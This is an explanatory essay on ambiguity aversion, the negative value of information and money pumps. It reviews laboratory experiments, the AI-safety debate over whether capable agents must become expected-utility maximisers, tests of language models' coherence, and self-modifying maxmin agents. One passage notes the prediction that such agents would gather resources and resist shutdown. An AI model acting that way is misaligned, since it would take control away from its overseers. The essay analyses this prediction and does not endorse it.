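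| Number on the ball | Colour | How many of the 21 balls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | 5 |
| 2 | blue | 5 |
| 3 | green | unknown |
| 4 | blue | the rest of the remaining 11 |

Each person first chose between two bets on urn U. One paid €10 if the number was 1 or 2, the other paid €10 if it was 3 or 4, and both paid €4 otherwise. Each person then chose between the same two bets on urn K, with €0.50 added to every payoff, after the experimenters had drawn the ball from that urn and shown everyone its colour. Finally, each person chose between the two bets they had picked, and 61.7% took the bet on urn U, giving up the extra 50 cents.

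Before the colour is known, a bet on 3 or 4 has a known 11 in 21 chance of winning. If the ball is green, its number must be 1 or 3, and the chance that it is a 3 could be anything from 0 to 11 in 16. An expected-utility maximiser who expects the 11 balls to split evenly between 3s and 4s on average still puts the chance of winning at 11 in 21, so they take the 50 cents.

An MEU agent's choice depends on how wide its set of priors is. If it thinks urn K holds between four and seven balls marked 3, and values money in proportion to its amount, it will accept the bet with the known colour for a bonus of 48 cents or more, so it would take the 50 cents too. With the widest set of priors, it would need a bonus of about €1.27.

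Two more choices measured each person's attitude to ambiguity. The percentages that Kops and Pasichnichenko report imply the following counts.

| Attitude to ambiguity | People | Gave up the 50 cents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Neutral | 68 | 37 | 54% |
| Seeking | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Ambiguity-averse people were more likely to give up the money, as the theory predicts. But more than half of the ambiguity-neutral people also gave it up, though according to the theory they had no reason to, so ambiguity aversion as measured in this experiment can't be the whole explanation.

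The measurement may be part of the problem. Of the 68 people classed as neutral, 56 chose the ambiguous bet when the chance of winning was about one in four, and the bet with known odds when it was about one half. An expected-utility maximiser would make the same choices, because an extra ball made each of those bets slightly better than the alternative. But so would someone who likes ambiguity when the chance of winning is low and dislikes it when the odds are roughly even, a common pattern in other experiments. The choice about the 50 cents was at roughly even odds, so some of the "neutral" people may have been ambiguity-averse at those odds.

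The method of payment may also have made the measurement of ambiguity attitudes less accurate. The experimenters paid each person for one of the five choices, selected at random at the end. Anyone who treated the whole session as a single lottery could hedge across choices, much as Raiffa's coin toss hedges between f2 and f3. In the two choices that measured ambiguity attitudes, the ambiguity-averse pair of bets and the ambiguity-seeking pair both win on 16 balls out of 42 when combined in this way, whatever the urn contains. An MEU agent who reasoned this way would have no reason to pick the ambiguity-averse pair. In Rotterdam, by contrast, each person drew a sealed envelope at the start containing the one decision that would count, so the random selection came before any of the choices.

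#### Did anyone refuse information?

Everyone in Heidelberg had already seen the colour of the ball from urn K, so nobody could avoid learning it. When people made the third choice, only the bet on urn U had known odds, so choosing it was much like choosing Ellsberg's urn with known odds. That choice is evidence about the value of information only if people would have valued the two bets equally, apart from the 50 cents, without seeing the colour of the ball from urn K.

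Kops and Pasichnichenko therefore have to assume that people held the same beliefs about both urns, that it made no difference whether the ball was green or blue, and that adding 50 cents to every payoff didn't change which bet they preferred. They checked the first assumption by asking people to estimate the number of green balls in each urn. The gap between a person's two estimates did not differ significantly between those who gave up the money and those who took it. This gives the assumption some support, but a more direct test would let people decide beforehand whether to hear the colour.

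The results also provide little evidence that people avoid information to protect a plan, as Siniscalchi's sophisticated agent does. Of those who gave up the 50 cents, 39% had backed different numbers in the first two choices, compared with 30% of those who took it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' behaviour looks more like that of Li's agents, who dislike partial news even when they can't change their bet.

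The journal version of the study, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, again finds that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible, and that this negative value correlates with ambiguity aversion. It also finds that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor ambiguity about the information's reliability can explain the results.

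### Messages that may be false

Information of ambiguous reliability should have a strong effect if people update prior by prior. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested this on 91 students at Princeton. Each student could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then named a colour, and a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether this message was true. The message was true if the chip was of one colour and false otherwise.

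This case has the same structure as the fair coin and the sealed box, with the chip in place of the marble. An MEU agent that updates prior by prior should therefore value the bet less than before whichever message it hears, and should be willing to pay not to hear one.

The experimenters measured what the bet was worth to each student before and after the message by asking for choices between the bet and a series of sure amounts. They also asked how much larger or smaller the $20 prize would have to be for the student to accept the message. They dropped two students who had repeatedly chosen dominated options.

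| | Averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Did not change their valuation | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued the bet more after the message | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Would give up money to avoid the message | 37% | 43% | 18% |

Most ambiguity-averse students didn't react to the message. Weak aversion doesn't explain this, since the median student in this group valued a bet on an ordinary ambiguous urn at $2.50 less than the same bet on the urn with known odds. Ambiguity-averse students were also no more likely than neutral students to give up money to avoid the message. The message should have been worthless but harmless to neutral students, so those who would pay to avoid it probably disliked something else about it, such as the extra complication.

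Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. The students may follow another updating rule, such as Hanany and Klibanoff's, under which an agent carries out the plan it preferred at the start. Or they may update prior by prior, but only after deciding whether to take a message into account. Someone who can disregard a harmful message need not pay to avoid it. Either explanation counts against the models of ambiguous persuasion and mechanism design in which the receiver updates prior by prior, at least as descriptions of people.

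People in Mannheim and Rotterdam changed their bets after the news, while most of the Princeton students ignored the news they received. This may be because "not yellow" and "the card is odd" are certain to be true and rule out some of the ways of winning. A message that may be false rules out neither colour, so it is easy to dismiss as noise. If so, the coin-and-box pump would work on fewer people than the theory suggests.

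Evidence of uncertain strength is harder to dismiss. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, describe an urn that holds either nine red balls and one black or nine black and one red, with equal probability. Someone fills a second urn with the same contents plus equal numbers of extra red and black balls, then draws one ball from it as a clue. With no extra balls, a red clue raises the probability of drawing red from the first urn from 0.50 to 0.82, and a black clue lowers it to 0.18. With 45 extra balls of each colour, a red clue raises it only to 0.53, and a black clue lowers it only to 0.47.

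When betting on red, an MEU agent that doesn't know which case it is in and updates prior by prior treats a red clue as weak and a black clue as strong. It values the bet as if the probability of red were 0.53 after a red clue and 0.18 after a black one. The two clues are equally likely, so the average is about 0.36, down from 0.50 before the clue, whereas a Bayesian's average would stay at 0.50.

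People often depart from Bayes' rule even when they know how reliable a clue is, so Epstein and Halevy, in a laboratory experiment in Toronto, compared a group given clues of known reliability with a group given ambiguous clues. The ambiguous clues significantly increased departures from the rule. In both groups, people who correctly treated a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery were more likely to follow Bayes' rule.

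### Would people stand by these choices?

Dominiak and colleagues and Bleichrodt and colleagues both conclude that theories of how ambiguity-averse people behave should give up dynamic consistency before consequentialism. Their data support this for the kind of news they tested, but how often people switch can't show whether switching is rational. A defender of resolute choice can accept their conclusion and still hold that people would do better to keep to their plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who suspect that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes, wouldn't be surprised to see people make further mistakes after the news.

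An experiment could address that question more directly by using Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion, under which an action is rational for someone who doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed. The experimenters would show people the decision tree, point out what they had given up, and let them choose again. None of the experiments in Mannheim, Rotterdam or Heidelberg did this.

The nearest evidence is people's confidence in their answers. In Mannheim, people who satisfied both conditions lost significantly less confidence between the first two choices and the last two than people who broke either. In Heidelberg, people were less confident in their choice with the colour known than in their choice without it, by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale among those who gave up the 50 cents and 0.41 among the others. Unsure people may be more willing to change their minds when someone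 explains the problem, but they may also just find bets with unknown odds hard to judge.

An explanation doesn't always change behaviour, though. In Rotterdam, everyone had to answer three comprehension questions correctly before making the choices with numbered cards, and the third explained how to hedge. Yet 43 of the 157 people still picked black for both odd and even, which gave them one fewer winning card than the hedge. With only 5 cents at stake, they may not have thought the hedge worth the effort.

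## Must capable AI agents become expected-utility maximisers?

The people in these experiments gave up a few cents at a time, and some may not have thought it worth the effort to do better. Writers on AI safety have long argued that a sufficiently capable AI agent wouldn't be so careless, and that its preferences would therefore have to fit expected utility theory. Their argument runs as follows:

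1. Capable agents don't give up things they want for nothing when they can see the loss coming.
2. An agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory will sometimes give up things it wants for nothing.
3. So capable agents will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

An agent could be an expected-utility maximiser without calculating anything, as long as some set of probabilities and utilities would predict its choices. People who accept the argument that capable AI agents must become expected-utility maximisers often also predict that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

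Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, gave a popular version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In his example, someone with circular preferences among cities will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. On this argument, her preferences should form a consistent order, but she may prefer any city. He presents the example as one of a "large family of coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility theory from the absence of exploitable weaknesses instead of from axioms.

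### Do theorems link expected utility to avoiding losses?

Thornley argues that the theorems Yudkowsky and others cite don't support the claim that departing from expected utility leads to losses. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
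- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if X is likely enough, but not if Z is likely enough.

An agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser exactly when it meets all four axioms. But losses don't appear in this theorem or in Savage's. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

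The complete class theorem comes closer to showing that capable agents must maximise expected utility. It concerns policies, which specify an action for every observation the agent might make. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some prior that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. A maxmin expected utility (MEU) agent has such preferences, so this objection doesn't exempt it from the theorem.

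The theorem still allows each of Ellsberg's choices separately. f1 has higher expected utility than f2 if the prior says the urn holds 20 red balls, and f4 has higher expected utility than f3 if it says 40. No single prior makes both choices strictly better, but the theorem requires one only when the two choices belong to the same policy, as they do in Gustafsson's coin toss, where the agent pays a fee whichever way the coin lands.

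#### Gaps in preferences

Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. She has a gap in her preferences, as Bewley's agent does; if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. An expected-utility maximiser has no such gaps.

As with Bewley's agent, a seller might get her to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down, which rules out the second swap.

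He also proves that this policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it reasons backwards. Suppose the agent turns down A to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C, but then C would also be worse than A, and the agent wouldn't have turned A down.

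In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that Thornley was using "coherence theorem" too narrowly. He gave a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and nobody can profit by leading it round in a circle, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. As Shah had acknowledged, an agent that can price every move already has complete preferences. The two largely agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Another commenter thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness itself.

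Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah's earlier criticism by arguing for a weaker claim, that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This claim doesn't need a theorem that covers every agent, because such a pressure could exist even if some agents can resist it. The question is then how strong the pressure is.

### What ambiguity aversion adds to the argument

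Thornley's defence of gaps doesn't cover the MEU agent, which has none. His policy also requires more of this agent. In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, the agent holds f4 minus 1 and can pay 1 more to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. If it declines, the policy forbids it from swapping to f3 later, because it originally valued f3 at 3.33 and the f4 minus 2 it refused at 4.67. But if it then hears "not yellow", it values f3 at 3.33 and its current bet at −1, so it can follow the policy only by choosing against its present preference. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same.

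Elga and Gustafsson supply some of what Thornley found missing, since their proof derives a loss from a particular departure from expected utility. They also wanted a result covering theories nobody has thought of yet. This generality is useful for AI because nobody knows how a future system will represent uncertainty.

But their proof leaves out several kinds of agent.

| Agent | Why the pump needn't work |
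|---|---|
| Has gaps in its preferences | It may have no ranking of the two bets after the news |
| Keeps to its original plan | It refuses the fee and then refuses the harmful swap |
| Uses ambiguity only to break ties | It won't pay even a small fee to avoid ambiguity |
| Has one probability distribution but breaks independence or continuity | It doesn't make Ellsberg's choices |

The last row shows that the proof doesn't establish the conclusion about AI, because an agent could escape this pump by giving up ambiguity aversion and still not maximise expected utility. For example, it might pay a penny to remove even the tiniest chance of a catastrophe. This violates continuity, and many people would find it strange, but the agent gets something for its penny and so doesn't suffer a sure loss.

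### Alignment writers on the maxmin rule

The alignment researcher Nate Soares wrote about MEU after talking to a friend who claimed to follow it. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he calls this friend Sir Percy. Sir Percy thinks a coin's chance of landing heads is between 40% and 60%. He won't pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1.10 on heads, because in the worst case it is worth 44 cents. He also refuses the same bet on tails, but gladly pays $1 for both bets together, which guarantee him $1.10.

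Soares describes two expected-utility maximisers who would behave as Sir Percy does. Paranoid Perry believes that nature chooses the coin's bias after seeing his bet, and always chooses the worst one for him. Cautious Caul believes that every possible bias exists in some part of the world, and cares only about the part where his bet does worst. So Sir Percy's behaviour alone can't show that he isn't maximising expected utility.

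This is also a problem for the argument about AI. If agents can have any beliefs and goals, expected utility theory fits all behaviour. Even someone who pays to trade in a circle can be described as wanting different things at different times. To predict anything about AI agents, a proponent has to say which beliefs and goals are plausible. It would be reasonable to rule out Perry's belief that nature reacts to bets, but that is an assumption about the agent and doesn't follow from the fact that the agent avoids losses.

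#### Soares's case against the rule

In *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, Soares argues that MEU gives bad advice even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. One of his examples is a tennis match. The better player wins 99 times out of 100, but the agent has no idea which player is better. A bookie offers 2 to 1 on whichever player the agent likes. For a stake of 1, either bet has a worst-case expected payoff of

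0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97,

so the agent refuses what looks like free money. If the match is already over, and the agent allows each player's chance of having won to be anything from 0 to 1, it would refuse even odds of a billion to one.

However, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose the player. It then has a one-half probability of winning whichever player is better, so the bet is worth 0.5. An MEU agent that judges the coin and the match together will accept. Once the coin lands, it would like to cancel, so it has to commit to the bet before the toss. Soares's example is therefore another case in which the agent does badly because it can't commit to a hedge.

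He also argues that MEU doesn't make an agent cautious. In his Game of Drawers, the agent faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays 2 in the first box and 10 in the second. Drawer A has a 99% chance of losing 1,000 and a 1% chance of winning a large prize, say 99,400 in the first box and 99,500 in the second, so its expected payoff is 4 or 5. An MEU agent compares the worst-case expected payoffs, 4 for A and 2 for B, and picks A. An agent that thought the boxes equally likely would pick B, which has an expected payoff of 6, against 4.5 for A.

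Soares concludes that the rule is cautious about one kind of uncertainty but not the other. But drawer A seems horrifying mostly because we imagine the payoffs as dollars. If they are utilities, an expected payoff of 4 is by definition as good as a sure 4, and an expected-utility maximiser would also take drawer A over a sure 3. Soares makes this point himself when he argues that caution belongs in the utilities. Someone who hates losing $1,000 should give that loss a very low utility, and then neither rule will recommend the gamble. The example shows that MEU isn't a general rule for caution, but Gilboa and Schmeidler didn't design it to be one.

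His most serious complaint is that the rule treats ignorance as a feature of the world. He sees no principled way to divide uncertainty into a part that the agent averages over and a part where it assumes the worst. The description of Ellsberg's urn clearly separates known odds from unknown ones, but in most real decisions evidence comes in degrees, and whoever builds an MEU agent has to decide how wide its set of priors should be. Choosing a single prior for an expected-utility maximiser is equally debatable, though, so both approaches are somewhat arbitrary.

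Soares allows that MEU may be a useful rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident.

#### Defences on the same forums

*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, the LessWrong post that compared bets to boots, also proposes a rule for bets the agent already holds. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a $9 bet on red or a $9 bet on yellow. Before the toss, this gamble is worth exactly $3, because the ambiguity cancels out. If the agent then gets the bet on red, that bet alone is worth $2 in the worst case.

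A naive MEU agent would now pay up to $1 for another toss, and then up to $1 for the one after that. A seller could keep charging until the coin returned the agent to the bet on red, and then continue. The agent's total loss has no limit, unlike the loss in Elga and Gustafsson's pump.

The agent in *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* avoids the money pump by remembering its hedge. After the toss, it still values the bet on red at exactly $3, so another toss would only add ambiguity. This adjustment, which the author calls "the ghost of a departed bet", depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The agent therefore escapes by giving up consequentialism, as a resolute agent does.

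A research programme called infra-Bayesianism defends imprecise probabilities on different grounds. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, it addresses the problem that the truth may not be among a Bayesian learner's hypotheses. This is likely for any agent much simpler than the world around it. An infra-Bayesian agent can describe the parts of its environment it understands, leave the rest open, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

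The programme's name for whatever selects the worst environment is "Murphy", but *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* doesn't require the agent to believe in an adversary. Planning for the worst case guarantees a minimum, and the agent does better if the environment isn't hostile. This answers Soares's caricature of an MEU agent as someone convinced that nature hates him. It doesn't show that the guaranteed minimum is worth what the agent gives up on average for it.

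### How much would exploitability cost an AI agent?

An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone offers it the trades. To run Elga and Gustafsson's pump, a seller must know what the agent finds ambiguous and how it plans, and must control what the agent learns. A seller with that much knowledge and control could often cheat an expected-utility maximiser too, by lying about the odds or betting on something whose outcome the seller already knows.

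Some successful institutions are exploitable in theory. Suppose a company's three-member board decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a cycle that makes a money pump possible. Companies nonetheless use majority votes and survive in competitive markets, presumably because such pumps are rare or voting has other advantages.

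But an ambiguity-averse agent can lose even if no one offers it trades, because it may turn down free evidence. An AI agent that runs experiments or searches for information constantly decides what to find out. If it avoided results that might undo its hedges, it would lose out whenever those results would have improved its choices. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Avoiding exploitation also takes computation and effort. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, and the effort of making its preferences consistent could instead go into learning more about finance or fraud. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to use shortcuts, but it gives little reason to expect them to follow MEU, which is usually harder because the agent has to work out expected utilities for a whole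 set of priors instead of one.

#### Would training remove it?

Suppose developers trained an agent on many rounds of the urn version of Elga and Gustafsson's pump and rewarded it for its average payoff. The table compares three ways of behaving for urns with 30 black balls and varying numbers of red balls.

| Behaviour | 15 red, 45 yellow | 30 red, 30 yellow | 45 red, 15 yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
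| Pays not to hear, and keeps f4 − 2 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Listens, and swaps to f3 only on yellow | 6.17 | 6.00 | 5.83 |
| Listens, and always swaps to f3 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 5.00 |

Listening and swapping only on yellow always earns at least 1 more than paying the fee, so training would discourage paying the fee whatever the urns contained. But the resolute agent also plans to listen and swap only on yellow, so a penalty for dominated choices could teach the agent to keep to its plans without teaching it to maximise expected utility.

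Training for average reward should also push the agent towards expected utility on tasks like those it was trained on. After enough rounds, the typical mixture of red and yellow would no longer be ambiguous, and the best policy would be the one that maximised expected payoff given that mixture. This gives much less reason to expect the same behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where the odds are most likely to be ambiguous and no reward has shaped the agent's choices.

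Training on a single choice between Ellsberg's bets might not discourage ambiguity aversion. If red and black balls are equally common on average, f1 and f2 earn the same, so an agent could always choose the bet with known odds without losing any reward.

### What current language models do

Researchers have begun testing language models for several of these properties. Most of the models described below are small by late-2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

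#### Do their choices fit one ranking?

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so occasional inconsistency could be noise. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) allowed for this when testing Meta's Llama models on choices between gambles. Each model had 30 tests, covering five sets of gambles in six question formats. Substantial evidence against transitivity was uncommon, and seven of the 11 violations came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

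*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test. Many studies assume that a model has one hidden score for each option and that random noise affects each comparison. If so, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and dataset, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

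These results count against representing a model's preferences with a single utility score for each option. They don't by themselves show that anyone could money-pump the models. If the model in the example chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would break the strict condition, but its usual choices would still rank A above B above C, with no cycle to exploit.

In one sense, every language model also maximises a noisy utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a language model must answer with one token (a word or part of a word), its rule for picking the token is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice. The language model's internal scores for the possible answers serve as the utilities. This holds for any single question, but a language model has consistent preferences only if it also gives an option a similar score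 when the wording or the alternatives change.

The models in that study responded coherently to the economic content of their options, but economically irrelevant features could also affect their choices. Their estimated attitudes to risk differed by a factor of nearly four between model families, enough to make them choose different investments.

#### Can a bookmaker beat them?

Wording also matters when researchers look for sure losses. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) calculates how much a bookmaker could make from the probabilities that a model gives to related statements. For a claim and its negation, the profit is half the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 1, so it can't exceed 0.5. The inconsistencies were large in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and persisted in one with 7 billion.

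The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but a bookmaker's median profit on its comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths was between 0.43 and 0.48. Models could also be nearly coherent within one question format and still lose when a bookmaker combined bets across two formats. The study proposes using this profit as a training objective, which would explicitly train models to avoid sure losses.

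Such tests can wrongly record a sure loss for ambiguity-averse agents. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) defines its Dutch books by letting the bookmaker buy or sell at the single probability that the model states. The agent with a narrow set of priors in the boots example would pay at most 2/9 for a bet that returns 1 on red, and at most 5/9 for a bet that returns 1 against red. If it reported these as its probabilities, they would add up to 7/9, and the test would record a sure loss. But the agent wouldn't sell the two bets at those prices, so no bookmaker could impose that loss. A training objective based on single prices could therefore remove a harmless gap between buying and selling prices along with real mistakes.

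#### Are they ambiguity-averse?

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an urn with unknown odds. Most of the models, which included small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, chose the known odds almost every time, a much stronger tendency than people usually show.

But it may not be ambiguity aversion in the sense that matters for money pumps. An expected-utility maximiser that thinks every composition of the urn equally likely is indifferent between the two bets, so it could always choose the known odds without lowering its expected utility. The models may also have learned the usual human answer to Ellsberg's famous problem from their training data. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by lowering the known odds to 49% or 45% and checking whether a model that avoids betting on a colour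 also avoids betting against it.

The tendency was also unstable in some models. Two of them, Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, moved closer to ambiguity neutrality when the researchers steered them towards sadness. Elga and Gustafsson's sophisticated agent pays because it can predict its own later choices. A model whose attitude to ambiguity changes with its apparent mood may not be able to predict its own.

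A choice between two gambles can't reveal whether a model would refuse information. To test this, researchers could describe the urn in which yellow pays 10 whatever the agent bets, and ask the model to choose between red and black. Before it chose, they would offer to tell it whether the ball was yellow, and let it pay a small fee not to hear. They would need to run the test with and without the model's earlier answers in view. A model that has written "I will bet on red" may stick to red because it can still see the plan, and so avoid the money pump without maximising expected utility.

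## Would a self-modifying agent keep its ambiguity aversion?

A language model that bets on red because it can still read its earlier plan avoids the money pump by accident. An agent that could rewrite its decision procedure or train its successor could avoid it deliberately. Suppose such an agent follows MEU, updates prior by prior and can predict its own choices. It compares whole policies by a rule, but it also compares its options afresh after learning something, and by its own standards only the fresh comparison makes it worse off.

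### What is a rewrite worth?

The example of the fair coin and the sealed box shows why. The agent holds a bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The coin and the box match if the coin lands heads and the box holds a marble, or if the coin lands tails and the box is empty. This time the agent can't avoid learning whether they match, and it can then swap the bet for a sure 0.4. If q is the probability that the box holds a marble, the agent's policies compare as follows.

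| Policy | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bet after either answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take 0.4 after either answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Keep the bet only after a match | 0.2 + 0.5q | 0.2 |
| Keep the bet only after a mismatch | 0.7 − 0.5q | 0.2 |

Before hearing the answer, the agent ranks keeping the bet highest. After either answer, it values the bet at 0, so it takes the 0.4. A rewrite that made it keep the bet whatever the answer would therefore be worth 0.1. If the agent could avoid the answer for a fee of 0.03, the rewrite would be worth only 0.03, the fee it would save.

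The rewrite doesn't change the maxmin rule. The agent uses that rule to decide that the rewrite is a good idea, and still uses it to compare policies afterwards.

The agent could instead replace itself with an expected-utility maximiser. If the replacement's probability for the marble is between 0.4 and 0.6, its probability for heads is also in that range after either answer, so it keeps the bet and does equally well. But a replacement that gives the marble a probability of 0.9 keeps the bet only after a match. The replacement expects 0.65 from this policy, whereas the original agent calculates a worst case of 0.2. The original agent would get 0.4 without the rewrite, so it would refuse this replacement even if it were free.

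The agent wants the rewrite only before it hears the answer. Afterwards, it would rather have the 0.4 than be forced to keep the bet. A naive agent never wants the rewrite, because it expects to keep the bet anyway.

Elga and Gustafsson note that Buchak, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier have all used resolute choice to answer arguments like theirs. A rewrite achieves the same result as resolute choice without requiring the agent to act against its present preferences, because the agent prefers the rewrite when it makes it and afterwards no longer has the disposition that made it exploitable. If a free rewrite were available at the start of Elga and Gustafsson's decision tree, a sophisticated agent would use it and refuse to pay the fee. A rewrite that costs something is less satisfactory, because the agent would still be paying for a result it could have had by declining the swap.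 However, one rewrite might protect it from many later pumps.

### Why can a single prior do as well?

The replacement with a probability near one half matches the original agent because of a general result, John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose that there are finitely many states and options, that the agent can randomise, and that its set of priors C is closed and contains every mixture of its members. Then

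max over π of min over P in C of E_P[π] = min over P in C of max over π of E_P[π],

where π is a policy and E_P[π] is its expected utility under the prior P. Requiring mixtures costs nothing, because adding them to the set never changes a policy's lowest expected utility.

The left side is the highest value, v, that any policy can guarantee under every prior. Let π* be a policy that guarantees v. The right side is reached at a least favourable prior P*, where the best policy's value is lowest. Because the two sides are equal, no policy yields more than v under P*. π* yields at least v under every prior, so it yields exactly v under P*. An expected-utility maximiser with the prior P* would therefore count π* among its best policies.

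In the coin example, the best policy yields 0.5 if q is between 0.4 and 0.6, and more if q is outside that range. Every q from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore least favourable, and these are exactly the probabilities that make the replacement as good as the original.

Elga's two bets work in the same way. If p is the probability of H, the best choice of bets has an expected payoff of 5 when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and more than 5 otherwise. An MEU agent that has a range of 0.1 to 0.8 for H and chooses a single policy for the two offers takes both bets, which also maximises expected payoff for any p from 0.4 to 0.6. If its range were 0.7 to 0.8, the least favourable prior would be 0.7, and it would take B alone, with a worst-case expected payoff of 7.5.

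Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is a similar result about rules for turning data into decisions. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, a rule that isn't best for any prior can always be replaced by one that is best for some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applied this to ambiguity. If someone chooses as Wald recommended, her preferences between acts may fit no probability distribution, but she will always choose as if she were maximising expected utility. This is true even if she uses Wald's minmax rule, which picks the decision rule with the smallest worst-case loss.

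Her preferences can violate the theory even though her choices never do. Suppose she can bet on red, bet on yellow or take a sure 2 from Ellsberg's urn, where a winning bet pays 10. If she can't randomise and has the widest set of priors, she takes the 2, because each bet has a worst case of 0. That choice doesn't maximise expected payoff under any single prior, since red and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls and at least one of the bets must therefore have an expected payoff of 3.33 or more. But if she can toss a fair coin to choose between red and yellow, she does so, because the toss has an expected payoff of 3.33 under every prior. She still prefers the sure 2 to either bet alone, but she never acts on that preference when the toss is available.

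The example also shows a weakness in replacing the agent with an expected-utility maximiser. The least favourable prior gives red and yellow a probability of 1/3 each, so a maximiser with this prior is indifferent between red, yellow and the toss. It might bet on red, which has a worst case of 0. When the prior leaves a tie like this, the agent has to build the policy into its replacement along with the prior.

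#### The same result for the smooth model

An agent that follows the smooth model gives each candidate prior Pᵢ a weight mᵢ and maximises

Σᵢ mᵢ · φ(Eᵢ[π]),

where φ is the curve that penalises spread and Eᵢ[π] is the policy's expected utility under Pᵢ. If π* is the best policy and the agent can randomise, no small step from π* towards another policy improves the total. For a smooth, concave curve, it follows that π* also maximises

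Σᵢ mᵢ · φ′(Eᵢ[π*]) · Eᵢ[π].

Up to a constant factor, this is an ordinary expected utility in which the slope φ′ reweights each prior. Because φ is steeper where π* does badly, priors that are bad for π* gain weight.

For example, suppose the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the box certainly holds a marble and that it is certainly empty. It ranks policies by averaging the square roots of their expected payoffs under the two hypotheses. It can take a sure 4, or a gamble that pays 9 if there is a marble and 1 if there isn't. Its best policy is to take the gamble with probability 8/15, which has an expected payoff of 6.67 with a marble and 2.4 without. The slopes of the square root function at these two values are in the ratio 3 to 5, so the agent acts as if the marble had a probability of 3/8. At that probability, the gamble and the sure 4 are equally good. An expected-utility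 maximiser that kept the original probability of 1/2 would value the gamble at 5 and take it every time.

### When would conversion be a loss?

A least favourable prior depends on the agent's options and goals, so it is not a stable belief. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 0.3 and a ticket that pays 1 if the box holds a marble. It takes the 0.3, as an expected-utility maximiser would if it gave the marble a probability below 0.3. If the ticket pays on an empty box instead, the agent again takes the 0.3, as an expected-utility maximiser would if it gave the marble a probability above 0.7. Neither the box nor the agent's evidence has changed between the two cases. If the agent knew it would face both choices, it would take both tickets, which together pay 1, instead of the 0.6 from two sure payments. An expected-utility maximiser could do the same with any probability from 0.3 to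 0.7.

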